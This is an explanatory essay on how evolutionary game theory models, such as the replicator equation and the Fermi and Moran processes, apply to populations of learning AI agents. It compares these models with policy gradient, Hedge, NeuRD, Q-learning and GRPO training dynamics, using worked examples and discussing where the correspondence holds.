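# What evolutionary game theory models can and cannot tell us about learning AI populations

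## What do evolutionary game models describe, and what is a learning AI population?

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how strategies spread or die out in a population when each strategy's success depends on what the rest of the population does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), Richard Lewontin first explicitly applied game theory to evolution in 1961, and John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the central ideas into wide use with a 1973 paper on conflict between animals. The theory began in biology, but economists, sociologists and philosophers later borrowed it because strategies can spread through imitation as well as reproduction.

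Researchers now also apply evolutionary game theory to populations of AI agents, which are programs that bid, negotiate or draw on shared resources on somebody's behalf and change their behaviour as they do so. The equations assume that strategies that earn more become more common. AI agents change in several ways, and only some of them resemble this process.

### Games and social dilemmas

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how well the player does, such as the number of offspring an animal has, the money a firm makes, or the reward a program receives in training. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may include choosing at random. The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only their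 own strategy.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With a common choice of numbers, the payoffs to one player are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

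The public goods game is a social dilemma that can have many players. Each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a common pot, which grows by some factor before all the players share it equally. If there are four players and the pot doubles, a player who contributes a unit gets only half of it back, which is a personal loss. Yet if all four contribute, each ends with 2 units, and if nobody does, each ends with 1. A lone free-rider among three contributors ends with 2.5. In a group of 64, if the pot still doubles, a contributor gets back only 1/32 of the unit, so the temptation to free-ride is stronger. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which AI assistants share one online service. Each assistant serves its own user best by using the service heavily, but if too many do so, it slows down for everyone.

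Classical game theory studies what perfectly rational players would do when each reasons about how the others will reason. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that some process makes strategies with higher payoffs more common, so players need not be rational or even understand the game.

### The replicator equation

The standard description of that process is the replicator equation. In the form given by Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, it reads:

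dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, πᵢ is the payoff that strategy currently earns, and π̄ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below, at a rate proportional to both the gap and the strategy's current share. The equation applies to a very large, well-mixed population, where "well-mixed" means that every agent is equally likely to meet every other.

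Suppose 90% of such a population cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma above. A cooperator earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 on average, and a defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89, so the cooperators' share changes at a rate of 0.9 × (2.7 − 2.89) = −0.171 per unit of time. When cooperators make up half the population, the rate is −0.375. Their share keeps falling because defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixture, and the average payoff falls from 2.89 towards 1. This kind of selection raises the share of strategies that earn more than the average, which can lower everyone's payoff.

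Some textbooks divide the right-hand side by the average payoff, which affects the speed of change but not its direction. In the version with separate generations, cooperators would fall from 90% to about 84% in one generation.

The equation cannot introduce new strategies, a limitation that matters a good deal for AI. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so a population made up entirely of cooperators would cooperate forever because there is no defector to copy.

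Biologists read the replicator equation as describing how some types reproduce faster than others. It can also describe imitation, a reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to a 1998 result by Karl Schlag. Each player picks another at random and compares payoffs. If the other earned more, the player copies that strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this procedure yields the replicator equation. A procedure by which agents change their strategies is called an update rule. This one is a form of payoff-biased imitation, in which agents are more likely to copy others who earn more.

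Different update rules can give different outcomes in the same game, and a more sophisticated rule does not always give a more sensible result. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that does worse than some alternative in every circumstance eventually disappears, provided all strategies are present at the start. But Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed in 2011 that such a strategy can survive indefinitely in some games if players know every available strategy, including ones nobody is using, and switch only to those that would currently earn them more.

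It is open to dispute how well imitation describes even human behaviour. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, leaving about 38% unexplained. It also cites experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what they earned. This is a problem for models of payoff-biased imitation, since people can usually see their neighbours' actions more easily than their earnings.

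### How the models treat conflict

The hawk-dove game is the usual model of fighting. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk attacks and keeps going until it wins or suffers an injury, which subtracts 4 from its payoff. A dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Two hawks have even chances of the prize and the injury, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves share the prize and get 1 each.

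A lone hawk among doves earns more than they do (2 against 1), and a lone dove among hawks also earns more than they do (0 against −1), so neither type can permanently take over the population. If p is the fraction of hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, finds that these payoffs are equal at p = 1/2. Hawks earn more and spread when p is below 1/2, and doves do when it is above. The population therefore settles at half hawks and half doves, where everyone earns 0.5 on average, half of what they would earn in a population of doves.

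In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, as long as that loss is greater than the prize. If the loss doubles to 8, only a quarter of the population are hawks, and the average payoff rises to 0.75. In this model, the amount of aggression depends only on the stakes, not on the animals' character. Garrido-Merchán applies this to AI, claiming that self-interested agents trained in an environment with a contested resource will settle at this ratio, and that changing it means changing the environment, not the algorithm. The algebra alone doesn't establish this, because the claim holds only if the agents learn in the way the equation assumes.

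The half-and-half mixture is also an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once it is common, a small number of agents playing another strategy cannot invade it. Call the common strategy S and the newcomer's strategy M. S is evolutionarily stable if, for every possible M, either S earns more against S than M does, or the two earn the same against S and S earns more against M than M earns against itself. In the hawk-dove game, every strategy earns 0.5 against an opponent who fights half the time, so the second condition decides. A newcomer who always fights earns −1 against its own kind, while the common strategy earns −0.5 against it. A newcomer who never fights earns 1 against its own kind, while the common strategy earns 1.5 against it, so neither newcomer can invade. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but the reverse is not true, and some games, such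 as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

"Half hawks" can mean that half the animals always fight or that every animal fights half the time, and the payoffs are the same either way. This ambiguity is useful for AI because the same mathematics can describe either a population of agents or the probabilities with which a single agent chooses its actions.

### Finite populations and chance

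Real populations are finite, so a better strategy can die out early by chance and a worse one can take over. Work on AI agents often uses two models of this.

The Fermi rule is a form of payoff-biased imitation. One agent looks at another, chosen at random, and copies its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−w × gap))

where the gap is the other agent's payoff minus its own, and w is the selection strength, a number for how strongly payoff differences affect who gets copied. The curve is S-shaped. Take the cooperator earning 2.7 who looks at a defector earning 4.6, a gap of 1.9. With w = 1, the cooperator switches with a probability of 87%. With w = 0.1 it is 55%, close to a coin toss, and at w = 0 copying is random. Mistakes are part of the rule: with w = 1, the defector would still copy the cooperator 13% of the time.

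The Moran process comes from population genetics. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, produces an identical copy that replaces a randomly chosen individual, so the population size stays constant. Fitness combines a fixed background value with the payoff from the game, and selection strength sets the weight of each.

If no new strategies appear, either process ends in fixation, with one strategy taking over the whole population. When payoffs make no difference, a single newcomer in a population of N takes over with probability 1/N, or 1% in a population of 100. With a constant 10% fitness advantage in the Moran process, that probability rises to about 9%, according to the formula in Traulsen and Hauert, so even a strategy with this advantage usually disappears if it starts with one individual. Fixation eventually happens even in the hawk-dove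 game, where both types coexist under the replicator equation, but the average time it takes grows exponentially with population size.

The two kinds of model also treat the size of the stakes differently, as *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out. Under the replicator equation, multiplying every payoff by ten moves the population along the same path faster. Under the Fermi rule, with selection strength w held fixed, the same change turns a payoff gap of 1.9 into 19 and makes copying the higher earner almost certain. Anyone who applies the Fermi rule to AI agents has to choose a payoff scale and a selection strength, and the choice can affect the result. Willis and colleagues, for example, rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and set selection strength to 1, so even the worst-earning agent, when compared with the best-earning one, copies it only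 73% of the time.

### Four ways an AI population changes

Training is the most familiar way. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it, and training adjusts them to improve a score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward an agent earns by acting. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions, and a policy gradient method adjusts the weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Another method, Q-learning, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, corrects the estimates after every round, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

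None of this involves copying other agents. Zheng and colleagues contrast imitation, in which an agent learns from what others do, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the consequences of its own actions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, to the development of a single organism rather than to the evolution of a species. Evolutionary models can still describe training in some cases, although that comparison seems to make them unsuitable for it. They can do so under the second reading of the hawk-dove mixture, in which xᵢ is the probability that one agent takes action i. For certain simple learning rules, these probabilities provably follow the replicator equation as the learning steps become very small.

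Behaviour also changes within a conversation, while the weights stay fixed. A language model agent, meaning a large language model that chooses actions or writes strategies in response to a prompt, responds to what has happened so far. If its partner defected in the last round, it may defect in the next. Game theorists would often not count this as a change of strategy. A player who begins by cooperating and then repeats the other's last move has one strategy throughout, even though its actions vary. The distinction is less clear when an agent has long-term memory, because it can carry a lesson from one conversation into the next without any training. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes changes to an agent's model, its context (which covers instructions and long-term memory), its tools and its overall architecture.

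Copying is the case closest to the original theory. A prompt or a written strategy is text, so another agent or user can copy it with almost no effort. The copying may still be inexact. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, a user learns which model a more successful peer uses and whether the peer told it to act selfishly or for the group, but doesn't see the strategy the model wrote. A user who copies the peer receives a different strategy that the same model wrote under the same kind of instruction. Offspring therefore resemble their parents only on average, whereas in the Moran process they are identical copies.

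Lastly, people adopt and drop whole models. Hammond and colleagues compare the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban to survival and reproduction. The closest thing to a record of model ancestry is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and build on each other's work. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Related models resembled each other, but two models adapted from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Ordinary asexual reproduction with random mutation would not produce this pattern. Developers were all changing their copies quickly and in similar directions. The study compared traits such as licences, languages and documentation, so it is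 evidence about how models descend from one another, but it provides little evidence about whether models inherit cooperative or aggressive behaviour.

Companies can retire commercial models for reasons other than being outcompeted. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users objected that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. Such a retirement removes a model for all its users at once, whereas the Moran process replaces one individual at a time. It also makes the population size, N, hard to define, because a million assistants running on one model could count as a million agents or as one. A modeller has to choose how to count them, since a newcomer's chance of taking over depends on N.

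These four kinds of change happen at different speeds, often at the same time. A company may retrain its AI model every few months while users change prompts weekly and each agent reacts to its partners within minutes. An evolutionary game model with one update rule describes one of these changes and treats the others as fixed.

### Theorem, forecast or demonstration

People who apply evolutionary models to AI make claims of quite different strength, sometimes with the same equation.

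A model can serve as a theorem about an algorithm, stating that agents who learn by a certain rule will, under given conditions, behave as the equation predicts. Supporting that claim requires a proof and a check that the agents in question really use that rule under those conditions. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes correspondences that are true by definition, those that rest on a theorem, and those that are only analogies of form, and complains that the literature presents many analogies as identities. One common example is treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment, which is correct only while they aren't learning too.

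A model used for forecasting needs accurate inputs as well as correct mathematics. These include measured payoffs, the actual update rule, the starting mixture, and some idea of who meets whom. Small differences in these can decide the outcome. In a simple bargaining game, two players each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. The philosopher Brian Skyrms found that under the replicator equation, a population arrived at equal division from about 62% of starting points and at unequal arrangements from the rest. If agents have even a modest tendency to meet their own kind, equal division becomes almost certain. A forecaster who knew the game perfectly but guessed wrong about who meets whom could therefore be badly wrong about the outcome. This is a problem of external validity, the degree to which a conclusion drawn in a model or experiment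 holds in the setting it is applied to.

The most modest use of a model is to show that something is possible, or that a verbal argument does not follow. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, defend such proof-of-concept models in biology. In one of their examples, a simple model by Peter Taylor showed that animals staying close to where they were born is not enough for altruism to evolve. Biologists had long assumed it was, because animals that stay live among relatives, but competition among those same relatives exactly cancels the benefit. Taylor needed no field data to show this gap in the argument. Servedio and colleagues do ask for evidence that a model's central assumptions are realistic, but they accept other simplifications, such as an infinitely large population, if these do not change the result. When an experiment contradicts such a model, the mathematics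 is still correct, but the model does not apply to that case.

One objection to demonstrations, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a modeller can get nearly any result by adjusting the dynamics and the starting conditions, so showing how an outcome could arise does little to explain how it did. The objection is strongest when everybody already knows that the outcome can occur. It is weaker for future outcomes, as with very large populations of AI agents, where a demonstration can at least alert designers to a danger.

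Comparisons between evolutionary models and AI agents need the same care. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, five language models taken together became more cooperative as payoffs grew into the usual range of whole numbers, while a finite-population evolutionary model moved towards defection. The paper calls this gap descriptive, not a test of the evolutionary model's predictions, because that model describes selection among rules and the language models were fixed agents with no selection acting on them.

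Willis and colleagues are similarly explicit about their simulation, in which 512 users copy one another by the Fermi rule. They call the analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it identifies which mixtures of models and instructions imitation would pull a population towards, but not how fast a real population would reach them. They also list factors they left out, including brand loyalty and switching costs. Turning the simulation into a forecast would require measuring how users actually choose between models and adding a developer who can withdraw a model.

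## When does a gradient-trained agent follow the replicator equation?

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) provides the best argument for applying the replicator equation to AI agents. It proves that an agent that learns only from its own rewards, without copying others, can change its behaviour as the equation describes if it learns in small enough steps. The methods that train most AI agents today use similar but not identical learning rules, and the difference matters most for rare strategies.

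### From reinforcement to the replicator equation

The rule in the proof belongs to a family that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s as psychological models of learning. In the version that Garrido-Merchán gives, called cross-learning, the agent keeps a probability for each action. When it plays an action and receives a payoff u, on a scale from 0 to 1, it raises that action's probability p by αu(1 − p), where α is the step size. It multiplies every other action's probability by 1 − αu.

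An action's probability therefore rises when the agent plays it and falls when the agent plays something else. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives the average change per step:

average change in pᵢ = α pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

Here uᵢ is the average payoff to action i, and ū is the agent's average payoff over all its actions. This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares. For example, an agent might play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with the payoffs divided by 5 to fit the scale. If the agent and its opponents each cooperate 90% of the time, it earns an average of 0.54 when it cooperates, 0.92 when it defects, and 0.578 overall. Its probability of cooperating changes by 0.9 × (0.54 − 0.578) = −0.034 times α per step. Apart from the factor α, this is the earlier rate for a whole population, −0.171, divided by 5.

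Each step depends on which action the agent happened to try, but if the steps are small, the agent takes many of them before its probabilities change much, and the randomness averages out. Börgers and Sarin showed that as the step size α shrinks, the agent's path converges to the path of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time.

The restriction to a finite stretch is important because, as Ianni (2011) points out, agents using this rule may never learn to play a Nash equilibrium, even one where any player who deviated alone would earn less. Any payoff above zero reinforces the action that earned it, so an early run of a worse action can build on itself until the agent almost never tries the alternative. Small steps make this less likely in any given period, but they don't rule it out forever. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin also describe cases that don't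 meet the conditions for their result, where a second effect appears alongside the replicator process. They call it "probability matching", the psychologists' term for choosing an option about as often as it pays off instead of always choosing the better one.

Machine learning researchers reached the replicator equation by another route. Their Hedge algorithm, also called multiplicative weights, is a version of it that runs in discrete rounds. Hedge keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and plays each action with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η is again a step size. After every round, the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes by a factor that depends only on the difference in their payoffs. The replicator equation has the same property. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra,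 Ay and Harré, 2026) divides the equation by xᵢ, which shows that the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average.

Hedge also limits an agent's regret, which is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. According to Garrido-Merchán, Hedge's regret after T rounds grows no faster than the square root of T (times a factor that depends on the number of actions), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponents do. This gives engineers a reason, unrelated to biology, to want agents that follow the replicator equation.

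### The assumptions behind these results

Both results concern an agent with a short list of actions and a separate adjustable parameter for each. A language model agent can reply with an enormous number of different texts and has no separate parameter for each one.

The agent is also assumed to face the same decision every time and get its payoff immediately. In most tasks for AI agents, the situation changes as they act, and the value of an action depends on what they do later. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) partly relaxes this assumption by showing that an agent can run Hedge separately at every decision point of a finite game, with payoffs weighted by how likely the other players and chance are to lead there. The regret guarantee still holds, but the bound grows with the number of decision points, and even Leduc poker, a tiny game designed for research, has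 936.

Assuming small steps is a stronger assumption than it seems. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared a model of biological selection, a model of imitation and the algorithm behind Hedge. All three approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink. With steps of ordinary size, they can behave very differently even in symmetric games with two players and two actions, including in whether they settle at all. Real training uses steps large enough to finish in reasonable time, so anyone who relies on the limit should check that the steps are small enough for it to apply.

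The agent's feedback must also be complete, or at least correct on average. Hedge requires the payoff that every action would have earned. Cross-learning requires only the payoff of the action it played, because its average update still matches the replicator equation.

Finally, the update must use each action's expected payoff. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues keep the replicator equation but score each action by multiplying its payoffs by the logarithms of the opponent's action probabilities, which makes the update a form of Bayesian inference. In the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time, cooperation then scores 3 × ln 0.9 + 0 × ln 0.1 = −0.32, and defection scores 5 × ln 0.9 + 1 × ln 0.1 = −2.83. Cooperation scores higher against every mixed opponent, so the update converges to cooperation. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses expected reward, so this result doesn't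 predict how trained agents will behave, but it shows that we can't predict defection just from knowing that an update has the replicator form.

### Why policy gradient is slow to pick up rare actions

Most agents trained by policy gradient use neither of these rules. Their networks produce a number called a logit for each action, and the softmax function makes each action's probability proportional to e^logit. Training adjusts the logits, which changes the probabilities.

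Suppose for now that every action has its own freely adjustable logit. Policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to how much expected reward would rise if that logit rose. Raising the logit of action i draws probability from all the other actions, by an amount proportional to pᵢ. The logit therefore moves at this speed:

speed of logit i = pᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

The right-hand side is identical to that of the replicator equation, a resemblance that *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes. But here it gives the speed of a logit, while the replicator equation gives the speed of a probability. Under the replicator equation, the logit would move at a speed of uᵢ − ū, with no pᵢ in front. Converting logits into probabilities brings in a further factor of pᵢ, and Hennes and colleagues obtain:

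dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ [ pᵢ (uᵢ − ū) − Σⱼ pⱼ² (uⱼ − ū) ]

A gradient-trained agent with a softmax policy is slow to raise the probability of a rare action for two reasons. It seldom tries the action, so the action is seldom reinforced, and when it is, the softmax turns a given rise in its logit into only a small rise in probability. Cross-learning adjusts probabilities directly, so only the infrequent sampling slows it. Hedge learns about every action in every round, so only the softmax slows it.

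With two actions, the formulas become simple. Let p be the probability of one action and let the gap be its payoff minus the other's. The replicator equation moves p at a speed of p(1 − p) times the gap, and policy gradient moves it at 2p²(1 − p)² times the gap. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive the same expression for agents learning to cooperate or defect. With a gap of 1, the speeds are:

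| p | Replicator equation | Policy gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000196 | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000002 | 500.5 |

No fixed learning rate can make the two speeds equal at every p. Doubling the learning rate would make them equal at p = 0.5, but the replicator equation would still be about 25 times faster at p = 0.01.

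This matters for claims about invasion, which are central to evolutionary game theory. If the payoff gap stays at 1, the probability of the better action rises from 1% to 50% in 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and 54 under policy gradient. Starting from 0.1%, the times are 6.9 and 506. Making the better action ten times rarer at the start therefore adds only 2.3 units under the replicator equation, but multiplies the time by almost ten under policy gradient. An evolutionary model may correctly predict that defectors can invade a population of cooperators and still mislead about a training run, because the run may end long before defection becomes common.

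Worse actions also take longer to disappear than under the replicator equation. An action that earns 1 less than its rival falls from 50% to 1% in 54 units of time instead of 4.6. If payoffs change in the meantime, the action may still be common enough to recover.

For a single agent with two actions, or a population of identical ones, the extra factor affects only the speed. Policy gradient and the replicator equation move in the same direction from every starting point and stop at the same places, so a replicator forecast of where such agents end up also holds for policy gradient, given enough time. The forecast can fail for two agents that start from different probabilities. Each still moves in the direction the replicator equation gives, but one may move much more slowly than the other, and in a game with several equilibria this can change which equilibrium they reach.

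With three or more actions, policy gradient and the replicator equation can move an action's probability in opposite directions. Suppose an agent plays three actions with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and they earn 9, 0 and 10. The average payoff is 7.3. The third action earns the most, and under the replicator equation its probability rises at a rate of 0.1 × (10 − 7.3) = 0.27. Under policy gradient it falls at a rate of about 0.03. This is because the first action also earns more than average and is played seven times as often, so its logit climbs faster and its probability rises while the other two fall. If the payoffs stay fixed, the agent eventually plays the best action almost all the time. In a game, payoffs usually change because the other agents are learning too, so the third action may no longer earn the most by the time its probability recovers.

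Some evolutionary conclusions still hold. Russell and colleagues credit Bernasconi and colleagues with a proof that evolutionarily stable strategies remain stable under softmax policy gradient in symmetric games. Agents that start close enough to such a strategy return to it. The proof covers only behavior near the strategy, so a forecaster can't use it to predict whether agents that start elsewhere will reach it.

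### Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors

Hennes and colleagues showed in 2019 how much the extra factor can increase regret. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the "even" player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The even player learned against an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The best fixed choice, always tails, would win 0.2 per round on average. Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant as the game got longer, while policy gradient's grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the step size tuned separately for each game length.

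When the learner also had a useless third action that forfeits the round, Hedge's regret still stayed constant, but policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent no longer approached the performance of the best single action. By the time the opponent switched, the policy gradient learner was playing heads almost every time. Tails and forfeiting had both become rare, so the logit for tails rose slowly and the logit for forfeiting hardly fell. As the logit for heads fell, some of the probability of playing heads shifted to forfeiting.

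The second example was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock earns 3 instead of 1 for beating scissors. In games like this one, the path of the replicator equation circles the equilibrium without settling, but its time average converges to the equilibrium. The time average of policy gradient's path did not converge to the equilibrium. When the payoffs changed every 1,000 steps, the replicator-based learner moved closer to each new equilibrium, while policy gradient stalled.

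The remedy in Neural Replicator Dynamics, an algorithm of the same name (NeuRD), changes one line of policy gradient so that each logit moves by uᵢ − ū, without the factor pᵢ. In small poker games and a bidding game, with neural networks as policies and rewards that reversed sign during training, NeuRD got closer to equilibrium than policy gradient and got there faster. These conditions were deliberately unstable, which is when a learner most needs to return to an action it has almost stopped choosing.

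### Natural gradient and exploration

NeuRD is a special case of an older idea, the natural gradient. Ordinary gradient methods measure a step by how far the parameters move, while natural gradient methods measure it by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Even a large change in a rare action's logit has little effect on behaviour, so a natural gradient method can make that change in one step. The factor pᵢ then cancels and each logit moves in proportion to uᵢ − ū, which gives exactly the replicator equation.

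A penalty on change can also produce the replicator equation. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that picks new probabilities to maximise expected payoff minus a penalty for moving away from its current ones. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions, the solution is Hedge's update, which becomes the replicator equation for small steps. Training for language models often includes a KL penalty too, but it usually measures distance from a fixed earlier model, as in the objective in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025). That penalty keeps pulling the agent back towards the earlier model, so it doesn't produce the replicator equation.

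Computing a full natural gradient for a large network takes a lot of computation. NeuRD avoids most of it by applying the natural gradient only at the final softmax, but its updates can be noisy when the agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. To correct for how rarely an action is chosen, the algorithm must divide by the action's probability, so a payoff from an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100, along with any random variation in that payoff. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) compares NeuRD with policy gradient in two simple single-agent control tasks. In ball-catching, NeuRD was less reliable without a correction that limits this effect, and nearly matched policy gradient with the full correction. In pole-balancing, it did substantially worse than policy gradient with or without the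 correction. The comparison favoured policy gradient because the experiments used the learning rates that suited it best.

Later results also do not support the idea that agents need replicator-like updates to play games well. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) carried out 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information and measured how badly a perfect opponent could exploit each agent. R-NaD, a method that builds on replicator dynamics, did not outperform well-tuned general-purpose methods such as PPO, a widely used form of policy gradient. The researchers suspect that earlier comparisons gave policy gradient too little entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping choices varied. The bonus also keeps actions from becoming very rare, which is where the extra factor does the most harm. The study measured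 how well the finished agents played, so an agent could do well without following the replicator equation during training.

Exploration changes the equation in a more basic way. Consider a Q-learning agent that chooses by softmax over its value estimates, with a temperature τ that sets how random its choices are. Garrido-Merchán gives the limit for small steps, which Tuyls and colleagues first derived in 2003:

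dpᵢ/dt = (pᵢ/τ)(uᵢ − ū) − pᵢ (ln pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

The first term is the replicator equation at a different speed. The second term raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones, much as mutation does in biology. The formula is exact for a variant of Q-learning that updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate. It is only approximate for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the action taken.

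The second term brings back actions that have almost vanished, so exploration supplies some of the variation that selection alone cannot. Exploration also shifts the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents settle at about 23% cooperation when τ = 1 and below 1% when τ = 0.2. An observer who saw 23% cooperation might look for a social explanation, when the agents are only choosing at random some of the time.

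### Shared parameters in neural networks

The analysis so far assumes a separate logit for each action in each situation. If only one logit changes, the probabilities of all the other actions change by the same percentage, as *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proves for the words a language model chooses between. For example, if one action's probability rises from a third to 40%, each of the others loses a tenth of its probability.

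In a neural network the logits depend on the same weights, so a training step that raises one usually moves others. Policy gradient then gives:

speed of logit i = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ pⱼ (uⱼ − ū)

Kᵢⱼ measures how much a step on logit j also moves logit i. With separate logits, Kᵢⱼ is 1 when i and j are the same action and 0 otherwise, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. NeuRD removes the factor pⱼ but keeps K, so a neural network trained with it doesn't follow the replicator equation exactly either.

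The effect can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose an agent plays three actions equally often and they earn 6, 2 and 1, for an average of 3. Under the replicator equation, the second action declines because it earns less than average. Now suppose the network represents the first two actions similarly, so that changing either action's logit moves the other's by half as much. The first action's high payoff then raises the second action's logit by more than the second's own low payoff lowers it, and the second action becomes more likely. Biologists call the equivalent effect in genetics hitchhiking, where a gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one. Forecasting how a neural network will learn therefore requires knowing which actions it represents similarly, as well as their payoffs.

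### The methods that train language models

Developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of policy gradient, to train many language models to reason. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Because of this comparison with the average, GRPO looks like natural selection, and Rad and colleagues describe it that way.

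GRPO's equation still contains the extra factor. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) derives this for a model's choice of its next token (a word or piece of a word). The expected GRPO update multiplies each logit's change by the token's probability, whereas a natural gradient would give the replicator form. Rad and colleagues find the same for whole answers, which they sort into a few recurring approaches to a problem. They also show that dividing by the spread of the scores weakens the effect, because the spread is small when nearly all answers earn the same score, and dividing by it then enlarges the update. With an accurate grader, the probability p of a wrong answer changes in proportion to [p(1 − p)]^1.5 instead of [p(1 − p)]². As p goes from 0.5 to 0.01, GRPO slows by a factor of about 5 relative to the replicator equation, and plain policy gradient by a factor of about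 25.

GRPO also departs from the replicator equation when several approaches are equally good. The equation leaves their relative shares unchanged, whereas under GRPO the approach that starts out most common crowds out the rest. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by three methods, used in 50%, 30% and 20% of its correct answers. According to the formula that Rad and colleagues derive, a method gains share among the correct answers only if its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares, here 0.38. Only the first method meets this condition, and it eventually takes over even though it is no better than the others. This matters for evolutionary models of cooperation, in which strategies with equal payoffs often coexist for long periods and their relative shares determine whether defectors can later invade.

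Rad and colleagues tested part of their theory by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Python programming while deliberately corrupting the grader. Accuracy rose when correct programs passed more often than incorrect ones and fell when the reverse was true, and the change came where the theory predicted. This supports using such equations to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall. It doesn't favour the replicator equation over policy gradient, since both predict the same turning point.

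Rare strategies are at an even greater disadvantage than the equations suggest, because GRPO learns only from the answers in the group. If the model uses a strategy 1% of the time and writes eight answers per group, about 92% of groups will not contain it. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. Training also tends to make rare strategies rarer. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy gradient algorithms reduce the variety of a model's answers during training, which limits later exploration, and proposes changes to prevent this.

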